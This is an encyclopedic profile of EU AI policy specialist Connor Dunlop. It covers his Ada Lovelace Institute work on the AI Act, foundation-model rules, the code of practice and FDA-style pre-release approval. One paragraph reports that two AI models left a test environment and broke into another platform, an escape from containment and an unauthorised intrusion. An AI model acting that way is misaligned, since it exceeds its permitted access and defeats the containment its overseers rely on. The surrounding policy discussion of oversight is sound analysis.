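# Connor Dunlop: career and work on European AI regulation

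## Who is Connor Dunlop?

Connor Dunlop is an AI policy specialist from Belfast who led the Brussels work of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute that studies how data and AI affect people and society. He first worked on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in public affairs (representing organisations' interests to lawmakers). He later worked on it for the institute, which campaigned to strengthen the law.

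Much of his published work is about how regulators should decide who is responsible for what, and when, given that a few companies build large AI models and many others turn them into products. The Ada Lovelace Institute's profile of Dunlop lists the main pieces: a briefing for the 2023 negotiations on the Act, a paper with the researcher Merlin Stein on what AI oversight could borrow from the regulation of medicines, and a piece on monitoring AI after release. He also helped write *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), which was published with the think tank Interface and makes a proposal on liability for AI agents, systems that carry out open-ended tasks with little human involvement.

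### Career

Nearly all public information about Dunlop's earlier jobs comes from two short official biographies. According to the institute's profile, he held communications and analytical roles at an international organisation, a think tank and a consultancy in Belfast. *Connor Dunlop*, an undated profile on the AI policy site of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), lists the UN Refugee Agency and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, as employers from this period.

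He then moved into EU public affairs, where he led his team's work on the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive and worked more broadly on EU data legislation. The Act and the directive were meant to complement each other. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ada in Europe* explains that the Act places duties on companies to prevent harm, while the directive would have helped people obtain compensation after harm occurred. The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

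The biographies do not cover Dunlop's education, name the public affairs employer or date any of these jobs.

Dunlop's start date at the institute can only be narrowed to a range. The post of European Public Policy Lead was vacant in June 2022, when the institute drew up a new job description for it. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) appeared on the institute's blog on 10 February 2023, but it lists no affiliations and all three wrote in a personal capacity, so it does not prove that Dunlop was on the staff by then. He is unlikely to have started much before the autumn of 2022, given his public affairs work on the liability directive, though public affairs teams often begin work on a law before the official draft appears.

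By early 2024, Dunlop was European Public Policy Lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute. The European AI Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute* gives him that title and took place shortly after negotiators had agreed the AI Act. Dunlop told the fund, which gives grants to civil society groups working on AI, that the last weeks of negotiation had been "all consuming" and had pushed the institute's wider research into the background. He said the social justice and digital rights groups among the fund's other grantees had taught him the need to keep people at the centre of the work. He said it is easy to become absorbed in the technology and treat its results as fixed in advance, when they depend on human choices such as how developers clean their data and whether a company tests a system for bias before using it.

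Dunlop spoke at conferences of the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 list in IAPP's *Speakers* also includes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Dragoş Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. In 2025 he took part in the session "Shaping Effective AI Risk Management: Industry Safety Meets EU Regulation", according to IAPP's *Connor Dunlop*. Both listings give his title as European Public Policy Lead.

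In the institute's profile, Dunlop runs its "influencing and engagement strategy" in Europe. In the OECD profile, his title is EU and Global Governance Lead, and he runs policy research as well as engagement, both in Europe and internationally. His own research there covers general-purpose AI, from assessment before sale to monitoring after release. The OECD title is probably the later one, since it resembles the title the institute was using by the summer of 2025, but conference biographies easily go out of date and the OECD page is undated.

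In summer 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute advertised a two-year post in Brussels to lead its EU and international policy work, with applications due by 8 September (*Head of EU and Global AI Governance*, 2025). The post clearly overlaps with Dunlop's job, but the advertisement does not name him, and the institute could have been hiring because someone had left, because a contract was ending or because it was reorganising. The OECD profile is undated, so neither source establishes whether Dunlop was still at the institute.

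### The institute and its Brussels post

The Ada Lovelace Institute dates from 2018 and has offices in London and Brussels. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, has funded and incubated it from the start. The institute's job advertisement *Researcher (EU Public Policy)* (2024) gives its mission as making sure that data and AI "work for people and society". The advertisement also says that the institute wants to reduce imbalances of power in debates about technology by bringing different groups together and producing evidence. Its methods include legal analysis, surveys and public deliberation, in which members of the public study a subject at length before giving their views.

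The Ada Lovelace Institute went to Brussels because of the AI Act. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and by July the institute had written a job description, *European Public Policy Lead* (2021), for someone to shape the draft rules by building up a European presence that the institute did not yet have. The contract was for 18 months, and half of the working time was for engagement and advocacy: getting to know lawmakers, officials and diplomats, forming coalitions with other organisations, and sitting on advisory groups.

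A year later, the job covered more than the one law. *European Public Policy Lead* (2022), the version of the Ada Lovelace Institute's job description in circulation shortly before Dunlop arrived, describes a two-year contract to support the institute's whole mission in Europe. Engagement still took up half the time, with a fifth for adapting the institute's research for European audiences and only 15 percent for policy research in response to events. Candidates had to have excellent networks in Brussels, while experience of data and AI policy was "highly desirable". Dunlop could offer both, as he had a background in public affairs and had worked on the AI Act.

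Alexandru Circiumaru held the post before Dunlop. EU Reporter (2022) quoted him as European Public Policy Lead in April 2022, in an article about the institute's recommendations for the Act. He later worked on competition cases at the European Commission, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute had already taken some of the positions that Dunlop later argued in public. It dates its first call to regulate foundation models, the large models on which other companies build, to early 2022, when Circiumaru held the post or it was vacant. The April 2022 recommendations also included regular evaluation of high-risk systems already in use, an idea that recurs in Dunlop's later papers.

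The Brussels operation grew while Dunlop led it. In spring 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute advertised for a researcher who would report to the EU lead. The job description listed the team's projects as risk assessment, governance of the AI value chain, liability, and comparisons between countries. The value chain runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that host it and build on it, to users and the people its decisions affect. By August 2025 the institute allotted 40 percent of the new head's time to strategy and engagement, 40 percent to policy research and its oversight, and 20 percent to managing people and resources. The senior post had begun as advocacy on one draft law but had become at least as much a research job, and Dunlop's long co-written papers fit that change.

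### The AI Act and the problem of general-purpose models

The Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted uses by whether they pose an unacceptable, high or low risk to safety and fundamental rights, according to a summary in the Open Legal Blog Archive. The law bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk uses, including many in hiring and law enforcement, are legal but must meet detailed requirements. It places few requirements on lower-risk uses, mostly for disclosure, such as telling chatbot users they are dealing with a machine.

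The middle tier's method comes from EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets the requirements before selling it. This works well for lifts and toys, which have a maker and a purpose and change little after sale.

Negotiations over the proposal lasted nearly three years before it became law. In the EU's usual procedure, the Commission drafts a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from the three institutions then settle a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. This stage is difficult for outside groups because they cannot attend the trilogues, where the most important bargaining happens, and must rely on briefings and personal contacts to have any influence. The trilogues on the AI Act ended in a political agreement in December 2023.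 The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) called the result imperfect but urged governments and the Parliament to approve it. The Parliament did so by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

Much of the difficulty in those years came from foundation models, which are AI models that can do many general tasks and on which other companies build applications. The Act's legal term is general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, and the Ada Lovelace Institute treats the two terms as similar and sometimes overlapping. Lawmakers had not planned for foundation models, and the term "general-purpose AI" entered the debate only with an amendment later in 2021.

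In a February 2023 article, Dunlop, Sabrina Küspert and Nicolas Moës clearly explained why general-purpose AI (GPAI) models did not fit the AI Act's risk tiers. The tiers depend on a product's "intended purpose", which EU product law assumes every product has, but a GPAI model has none. The article gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which by then was running in more than 600 applications with over 100 different intended purposes. An application that sorts job applicants is high-risk and one that writes advertising copy is not, even if both use the same model. The model's developer may never have heard of either application.

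Another question was who should comply with the Act. The draft assumed that one entity places a system on the market and is responsible for it. Engler and Renda (2022), in a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, called this a "linear view" of the value chain and described seven common arrangements that don't fit it. With a GPAI model, the company that understands the training data is often not the one that knows the final use, and neither can fully assess the risks alone.

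How the developer releases the model makes this harder still. Küspert and colleagues compared two methods. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let other companies send it requests through an application programming interface (API), as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. It can then set conditions for access, watch for misuse and cut off customers, but customers may be unable to test the model properly or retrain it. Alternatively, the developer can publish the model for anyone to download and modify, as Stability AI and RunwayML did with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Customers can then inspect and change the model's internal values if they can pay for the computing power, but the original developer loses control over what happens next.

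The paper presented neither API access nor open release as plainly safer or fairer. API access allows more guardrails but concentrates control in the most powerful companies. Open release spreads control and lets a wider community study the model, but it had already led to racist and sexist outputs and to lawsuits over copyrighted images. The paper also warned against treating all open-source releases alike, since some come from volunteers and others from companies with a commercial plan, such as selling hosting or a better version of the free model.

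They therefore wanted lawmakers to set the same requirements on design, quality and reliability however a developer releases its model, because otherwise companies would pick the route with the lighter rules. The methods of checking compliance could differ. The article left much open, including how to define general-purpose AI in law and how to give affected people a say, and it did not propose wording for the Act. But it did point out that duties tied to the final use would leave a gap, because they would fall mostly on the companies at the end of the chain, which often had the least power to fix a fault in the model.

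The final Act kept the risk tiers for uses and added separate rules for GPAI models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Whether a model falls into that category depends on its capabilities. Soder and colleagues note that regulators can estimate these from benchmark tests or from the computing power used to train the model.

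## What did Dunlop argue for in the AI Act negotiations?

Dunlop argued that companies that build large AI models should share legal responsibility for making them safe, and that the EU needed a central regulator able to check their work. The final AI Act includes both ideas but leaves most of the checking to the developers.

In *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations* (Hendrix, 2023), a podcast interview released as the trilogues resumed that autumn, Dunlop gave his clearest example, a small company that builds a product on another company's model. The draft Act required providers of high-risk systems to check the quality of the data behind them, including for bias. But a small company may be unable to do this because it has no access to the data its supplier used to train the model. Dunlop said this made full compliance "arguably impossible" for such a company, and that the negotiations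 had rightly turned to splitting the duties between the developer and the businesses that build on its model.

In the February 2023 article on the value chain, Küspert and colleagues had already argued that the same rules should apply however a developer releases its model. They also thought governments would need much more technical expertise, and perhaps help from academics and civil society groups with independent access to the models. The institute later campaigned for all three.

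### The institute's five demands

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) was its briefing for the trilogues. It has no named author but lists Dunlop as the contact, and he explained the reasoning to Hendrix. The Council had adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Much of the briefing is therefore about which existing text to prefer, and the institute usually chose the Parliament's.

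The institute's top priority was a central AI Office. The Commission originally planned a board of experts from the member states, with national regulators doing most of the enforcement. Dunlop told Hendrix that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had shown the problems with relying on national regulators, and that some smaller countries had said they lacked the technical staff to oversee AI. A central office could build that expertise and share it. The institute wanted the office to coordinate cross-border cases, watch for new risks and publish serious incidents, including near misses. It also wanted large developers to pay a fee towards the office's cost.

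The second area was foundation models. A fault in one can spread to every product built on it, and its developer knows far more about it than any regulator. The institute wanted developers to notify regulators when they began a large training run, and to disclose the computing power used and the results of capability tests. A third party would then assess the model before its release. The developer would give only limited access at first, and regulators could delay or block a full release if serious problems appeared. The institute pointed out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users while still a test version. It also wanted to remove a clause in the Council's text that seemed to let developers avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

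Dunlop was more tentative about open-source models. The institute wanted them to follow the same rules as other foundation models, and Dunlop cited Meta's Llama 2 as a model that a large company had released openly for commercial reasons. If the law exempted such models, smaller companies would be building on technology that nobody had to make safe. But he called this "a very precautionary approach" and said the question was not settled. He said cheaper ways to train and adapt models might let smaller groups compete, and the AI Office could then lighten the rules for open models that served the public. The institute put a strong regulator first on its list partly because a cautious rule is easier to defend if someone has the power and knowledge to relax it.

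The institute's third demand was for an "ecosystem of inspection", in which people outside the company would keep testing a model after release. Volkswagen's emissions scandal had shown that a manufacturer can cheat a one-off test, and AI models can also change after the test. The institute therefore wanted approved researchers to have access to models, with legal protection if they acted in good faith. Dunlop said outside researchers had different incentives from a company's own testers. The institute also proposed an EU benchmarking institute to develop better tests. It cited civil aviation, which monitors and documents incidents and where the risk of death fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not separate the effect of incident reporting from that of better aircraft or training.

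The institute wanted to keep the Commission's original approach to high-risk uses, which classed every system on the Act's list as high-risk because of the area where it was used. The Council and the Parliament had both proposed a "filter" that would exempt some of these systems. Dunlop objected that the filter let companies excuse themselves from the rules. He preferred to start with the full list and have the regulator issue guidance later on uses that turned out to be safe. The institute also wanted the Commission to be able to add whole new areas to the list.

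The last demand concerned affected persons, people subject to an AI system's decisions who may never have used it. In the original draft, the chain of legal roles ended with the "user", meaning the organisation using the system, so a student graded by an AI system had no role. The institute wanted the law to define affected persons and give them rights to complain, receive an explanation and go to court. It also wanted to require organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to have a standing citizens' panel advise the AI Office.

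### The case against

The Council argued that a filter was needed because a list of areas would catch many systems that were unlikely to cause serious harm. For example, software that finds duplicate applications might count as high-risk because an employer uses it in hiring. The institute's alternative would also have exempted harmless systems, but only after a regulator had looked at the evidence, and their makers would have paid the full costs until then. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should decide whether a system was harmless, and who should bear the consequences of a mistake in the meantime.

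Open-source models involved a similar trade-off. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) argues for lighter rules on the grounds that open models can help research and economic growth, and that publishing a model's parameters and design details already makes it fairly transparent. The institute replied that companies also publish models for commercial reasons, and it noted an argument that an exemption could hurt small businesses by shifting the burden of compliance to whoever adapted the model.

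The most serious challenge came late in the negotiations, in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the risks lay in the uses of AI and that the Act should regulate those uses rather than the underlying technology. They opposed untested legal requirements for foundation models and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead. Developers would publish model cards describing each model's capabilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first, though repeated breaches might lead to some later. The three governments wanted rules that would allow European AI companies to emerge and compete.

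Dunlop had already accepted part of this argument. He told Hendrix that he could see why OpenAI did not want the law to label its GPT models high-risk, since some of the risk came from where people used them. He also said AI labs themselves complained that there was no good science for measuring AI systems, which supports the governments' worry about untested requirements. But he concluded instead that the EU should help develop that science and that large developers could help pay for it. Regulating only the uses would also not have solved the problem of small companies that cannot see their suppliers' training data.

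### What the final Act adopted

The table compares the institute's main demands with the Act that the Parliament and Council adopted in 2024.

| Demand | What the 2024 Act provides | In the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A central AI Office with strong powers | The Commission acts through its AI Office (Article 64). It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine developers (Articles 91–93 and 101). | Yes |
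| A fee on large developers to fund the Office | No fee. | No |
| Duties on model developers | All must have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, and most must document the model and inform companies that build on it (Article 53). Those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Article 55). | Yes |
| Notice of large training runs | Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching a computing threshold, or of learning that they will reach it (Article 52). | Partly |
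| Third-party assessment before release | No general requirement. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model (Article 92). | No |
| Staged release | No requirement. | No |
| No exemption for open-source models | Open models are free of some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk (Article 53). | Partly |
| No escape through a disclaimer | Model developers cannot disclaim their duties under Articles 53 and 55. | Yes |
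| Access and legal protection for outside researchers | No such scheme. | No |
| An EU benchmarking institute | No institute, but the Commission must encourage work on benchmarks (Article 15). | Partly |
| No filter on the high-risk list | Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk (Article 6). | No |
| A power to add new high-risk areas | The Commission can add uses within existing areas (Article 7). It must review the need for new areas every four years (Article 112). | Partly |
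| Rights assessments before use | Mainly for public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance (Article 27). | Partly |
| Rights for affected persons | Rights to complain (Article 85) and to an explanation of some decisions (Article 86), but no definition of the term and no new right to go to court. | Partly |
| A standing citizens' panel | An advisory forum of companies, academics and civil society groups (Article 67), without a citizens' panel. | No |

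The filter in the final Act exempts only systems that do a limited procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions or prepare for a human assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. As Dunlop had feared, the company still decides whether its own system qualifies, but it must write down its reasons and register the system.

The institute wanted the Act to cover every foundation model, including open-source ones, with the AI Office able to make exceptions. Lawmakers instead gave open-source models lighter duties by default, unless they pose systemic risk. This still addresses much of Dunlop's concern about large companies, because their most powerful models do not qualify for the lighter duties.

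These matches do not show that Dunlop or the institute changed the law. The three demands marked "yes" were already in the Parliament's position before the briefing came out, and other groups were pressing for many of the same things. Most of the institute's demands that went beyond the Parliament's text failed, including the developer fee, third-party assessment and staged release. The institute may have helped the Parliament's negotiators defend the rules on foundation models against the three governments, but the trilogues were closed and there is no direct evidence either way.

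### The code of practice

The Act sets out the duties of general-purpose AI developers in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. In early 2024, Dunlop told the European AI Fund that this looked likely to be an "industry-led voluntary code", and that such codes had a poor record of holding companies to account. He expected companies to put their own interests ahead of safety at critical moments unless strong regulation stopped them. He wanted all the relevant groups to help write the code, and the Commission to make it binding through further legislation.

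The code published in July 2025 was voluntary, but industry did not lead it. *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes how independent experts wrote it while the AI Office ran the drafting process with a wide range of groups. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and, for models that pose systemic risk, safety and security. The safety chapter asks companies to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, which partly provides the third-party assessment missing from the Act.

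Most of the large developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The Commission can give the code general validity across the EU, which would be close to what Dunlop wanted, but the code was still voluntary in 2026.

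Developers had to meet their duties from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year and held technical discussions with companies instead. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to investigate developers and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

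A security incident in July had already exposed a weakness in these arrangements. Two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. There was also a legal problem, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to Uuk's summary of New York Times reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

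*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. That month, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depended on companies' own declarations, which they wanted the EU to be able to verify. The institute had made a similar argument in 2023. The incident makes the institute's demand for disclosure from the start of training look more reasonable than it may have seemed then, though disclosure alone would not have prevented the break-in.

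### The AI Office's staff and the 2026 delay

Checking companies' claims requires staff, and the EU's staffing falls far short of what the institute had in mind. Its briefing cited two British regulators for comparison: the Civil Aviation Authority, with over 1,000 staff and £140 million in revenue, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, with around 700 staff and £90 million. The institute expected an EU agency for AI to have much more money than either because the EU market is much larger.

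In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, a Commission official told Soares. Many of them do not supervise companies, since the Office also has units for robotics, health and innovation, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The two units that do most of the enforcement had 72 people between them, 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more enforcement posts for 2027, on initial one-year contracts and subject to the budget. That would bring the total to around 110. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose AI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

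The aviation comparison is rough. Few companies build the most powerful models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems, so the Office may not need 1,000 people. It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, whose vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, Dunlop's co-author on the value chain article. But Dunlop was right to worry about relying on national regulators, which are also behind. Gao reports that by March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

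Those authorities now have more time because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate moved to 2 August 2028, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI developers began on schedule.

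The delay also covers the fundamental rights assessments, which organisations will have to carry out from December 2027. Dunlop predicted that companies would use the filter to avoid the high-risk rules, but no one will be able to tell whether they do until that date at the earliest.

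## What did Dunlop and Merlin Stein take from the regulation of medicines?

The main idea Dunlop and Merlin Stein took from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was that a company should have to prove to a regulator that a risky product is safe before selling it. They applied this idea to foundation models in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), when Stein was a doctoral candidate at the University of Oxford. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop later wrote about monitoring after release in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024).

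*Safe before sale* came out on 13 December 2023, days after negotiators had agreed the AI Act, so it was too late to change the law's main terms. Stein and Dunlop wrote it, but the views in it are officially the institute's.

The FDA comparison was already popular. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had asked the US Senate for an FDA-like safety review, and 43 submissions to a US government consultation on AI had mentioned the agency. But few people had worked out how the FDA's methods would apply to an AI model with no single purpose. Stein and Dunlop reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts: three from leading AI labs, two from firms that evaluate or audit AI, nine from civil society and six who knew medical software regulation, including former FDA leaders.

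Dunlop and Stein acknowledge that they interviewed a small sample of people, many of whom may strongly favour the FDA model. They also did not try to establish whether the FDA's approach is the best one for AI. The paper is therefore more useful as a design for FDA-style regulation of AI than as evidence that it would work better than the alternatives.

### How the FDA oversees high-risk devices

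The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III is for devices that could cause severe harm, and about 2 percent of medical software falls into it. Stein and Dunlop explain the FDA's process using imagined AI software that finds a vein in a patient's arm and guides a robot to take blood.

The developer first works out the risk class, which determines how much testing the product needs, and starts keeping detailed records of its data and algorithms. A new drug would then go through animal tests, but software like this usually skips them. Next, the developer proposes a test protocol that includes the endpoints, the results the trial will measure to show that the product is safe and works. The trial cannot start until the FDA approves the protocol. In the example, the developer tests the software on 50 patients at each of 15 sites and aims to show 98 percent accuracy and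 shorter waiting times.

FDA staff then review the results. They can demand more data, inspect the developer's records and premises, and consult an outside committee that may include patients. This review is an approval gate, which means the product cannot be sold until the regulator accepts the evidence. Unclear evidence is enough to keep it off the market.

The FDA continues to monitor devices after approving them. Each device has a unique identifier, which helps the agency trace the cause of a fault, and developers must report harmful incidents. In the example, the FDA checks 1 percent of the patient data every six months. After a safety incident, it inspects the developer's internal emails, and it can order a recall if the software proves unsafe. The developer can update the software under a plan agreed in advance, but a new use needs a new approval.

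The results of a drug trial are credible even though the developer hires the contractor that runs it, because the FDA approves the protocol beforehand and can check the underlying data. This matters for AI, where the debate often focuses more on who carries out a test than on who sets its terms.

### One model, four sets of checks

A gate works best where a risk is already visible but has not yet spread. That point is fairly easy to find for a drug, because the harm starts when the drug reaches patients, but much harder to find for a foundation model. Stein and Dunlop give the example of reports that people had used GPT-4 to write code for phishing. The risk may have arisen in training, when the model learned to program, or at release, when the developer allowed such requests. It could then have spread through a chatbot, an API, a leak or another company's product.

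They therefore proposed checks at four layers: data and computing power, the model, the application, and the market after release. Suppose a company plans to train a large language model, and a software firm later wants to use the model to decide which patients a hospital's doctors should see first.

Before training, the company would notify the regulator of its plans, much as device makers consult the FDA early. A register of advanced chips, modelled on the FDA's device identifiers, would help the regulator spot unreported large training runs. The company would also document its training data, the model's capabilities and the risks it expects.

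After training, the company and outside auditors would test the model, including by trying to make it produce harmful output. The regulator might also want a small trial in a sandbox, a controlled setting with real users. The company would submit all the results to the regulator, which would decide whether the model could go on general release. Until good tests existed, the company might have to limit access to a small group such as vetted researchers.

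Before the hospital could use the model, the software firm would have to assess the risks of this particular use and give the health regulator evidence from a realistic setting, such as a study of how the system ranks patients. It would not have to repeat the tests of the underlying model. Stein and Dunlop took this approach from the FDA's rules for off-the-shelf software, which needs further approval when a company puts it to a critical use that the FDA has not yet approved. A firm that used the same model to write advertising copy would not need this second approval.

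The system might also keep ranking patients too low when they describe their symptoms in poor English. The software firm would have to report this even if nobody had come to harm, and patients could complain to an AI ombudsman. The regulator could inspect both companies, which would have to restrict or withdraw the model if the problem were serious enough. Dunlop and Stein left open whether recalling a foundation model is feasible. Recall would be hardest for an open model, since nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

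### The principles and the main recommendations

Stein and Dunlop drew five principles from the FDA:

1. Evaluate and audit models throughout the value chain, with more scrutiny where the risk is higher.
2. Let regulators examine critical safety evidence themselves, with support from third parties.
3. Keep regulators and outside evaluators independent of the companies.
4. Give evaluators and civil society controlled access to models.
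5. Require approval before release, with the burden of proof on the developer.

The second principle depends on the claim that companies' own tests, and tests by contractors they hire, are consistently worse than tests by accredited third parties or governments. Most of the studies behind this claim are about financial auditing. They are good evidence that auditors go easier on clients who pay them, but financial auditors check against settled accounting rules, whereas AI auditors in 2023 had nothing comparable.

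The most consequential of the 16 recommendations would require a regulator's approval before a foundation model could be released. Others would make third-party audits part of the approval process, let regulators inspect companies' premises, protect whistleblowers, and divide legal liability fairly along the value chain. Dunlop and Stein note that doctors have been slow to adopt AI partly because it is unclear who is liable when it makes a mistake.

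Dunlop and Stein accepted that nobody yet knew exactly what standards a model should have to meet. They wanted the gate to start with light requirements, mostly for disclosure and exploratory tests. The regulator would tighten these as it learned, through binding guidance, which is quicker to change than a law. They left open which models would have to pass the gate, but suggested considering a model's abilities before release and its number of users afterwards.

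The FDA also gained its powers gradually, often after disasters. In 1937 a medicine made with an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required a safety review before sale. Stein and Dunlop wanted AI regulators to have such powers before a comparable disaster.

### Who would pay

The paper repeats the briefing's call for a well-funded regulator and a fee on large developers, and points to medicines regulators as a model. The FDA had a budget of about $8 billion in 2023 and got around half of it from fees on the companies it oversees. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the FDA's EU counterpart, gets 80 percent of its funding from fees and charges. Only developers above some threshold, such as a level of annual turnover, would pay the proposed fee.

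Funding the regulator through industry fees is in some tension with the third principle, since the Ada Lovelace Institute also argues that oversight finds more problems when it does not depend on industry money. Dunlop and Stein answer that the fees would be compulsory and would protect the regulator from political budget cuts. A company could not take its money elsewhere after a bad result, as it can with a private auditor. But a regulator that gets most of its income from a few AI companies might still hesitate to take action that would shrink them.

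Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a different way to separate assessors' funding from their findings. Companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would support outside assessors without creating a new regulator, but it would not give anyone the power to block a release, and someone would still have to decide who counts as independent.

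### The limits that the authors admit

The multi-stage clinical trials the FDA requires can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies and can lead to monopolies and high prices. Stein and Dunlop take their remedy from the EMA, which gives small companies advice and reduced fees. The EMA's approval rate for small companies' applications rose from 40 percent in 2016 to 89 percent in 2020. Stein and Dunlop also suggest faster procedures for clearly beneficial AI, for example in scientific research. These measures would help, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments beforehand, not from the agency's decision. Lower fees would leave most of that cost in place.

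The FDA also concentrates on direct risks to life and can miss harm to society. One healthcare algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it relied on past spending, a problem that a clinical trial of a single product may not reveal. For such risks, Dunlop and Merlin Stein recommend public impact assessments, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information and legal action that do not require proof of individual harm. These measures would go well beyond what the FDA does, so the FDA's record can't show whether they would work.

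The third problem is reliance on industry for expertise. About a quarter of the members of FDA advisory committees had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, and the agency often waived the rule that should have excluded them. The consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while also working for companies that sold opioids. Dunlop and Stein prefer the EMA's approach, which bars its experts from having financial interests in the industry and publishes their CVs and declarations. That may be hard to copy in AI, because so many of the people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them.

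Another weakness, which could matter a lot for AI, is the FDA's faster route for devices that resemble an approved one. Over several generations, the devices can become very different from the original. AI companies constantly release new versions of their models, so a regulator would be under pressure to create a similar shortcut.

### Third-party assessment in Europe

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 briefing on the AI Act had already called for third-party assessment before release, and Dunlop returned to the subject after *Safe before sale*. The institute lists *An infrastructure for safety and trust in European AI* among his featured work. Its subtitle, "Mandating independent safety assessment", gives the main proposal, which is to make the assessment compulsory for companies.

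Lisa Soder, who has written with Dunlop about AI agents, similarly argues in a position statement for Interface that outside assessment would protect citizens and give European companies the confidence to build on general-purpose models. She wants the AI Office and member states to help create a market for assessors through grants and competitions, and to consider building up public evaluation bodies like those in France and the UK. These measures would partly answer the objection that too few qualified assessors exist, but they would take time.

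If companies choose and pay the outside evaluators in the EU's code of practice, those evaluators are still contractors in Stein and Dunlop's terms. The Commission has drafted detailed rules for evaluating models itself. Uuk (2026) commented on them in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The draft rules bring the EU closer to the principle that a regulator should examine the evidence directly, but they do not create an approval gate.

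The institute has kept the idea. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) wrote for the institute that AI should be "safe before sale". Parker also wrote that the UK and EU were choosing lighter rules than they had planned, while the public wanted stricter ones.

### Does the analogy hold?

The AI Now Institute (2024), a US research organisation, thinks the FDA's approach works best for applications, where a regulator can test whether a product does a particular job safely. It sees "potentially intractable challenges" in applying the approach to base models, since nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for base models. AI Now would still require developers to document their base models and training data, because regulators need this to evaluate the applications.

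AI Now did not oppose the project, and Sarah Myers West, who works there, was one of the 20 interviewees and commented on the paper. AI Now's *I. The Food and Drug Administration* focuses on pharmaceuticals and refers readers to Stein and Dunlop for medical devices. Devices resemble AI more than drugs do in one respect, because their software can change after sale. But a medical device still has an intended use, so the comparison with devices doesn't answer AI Now's main objection.

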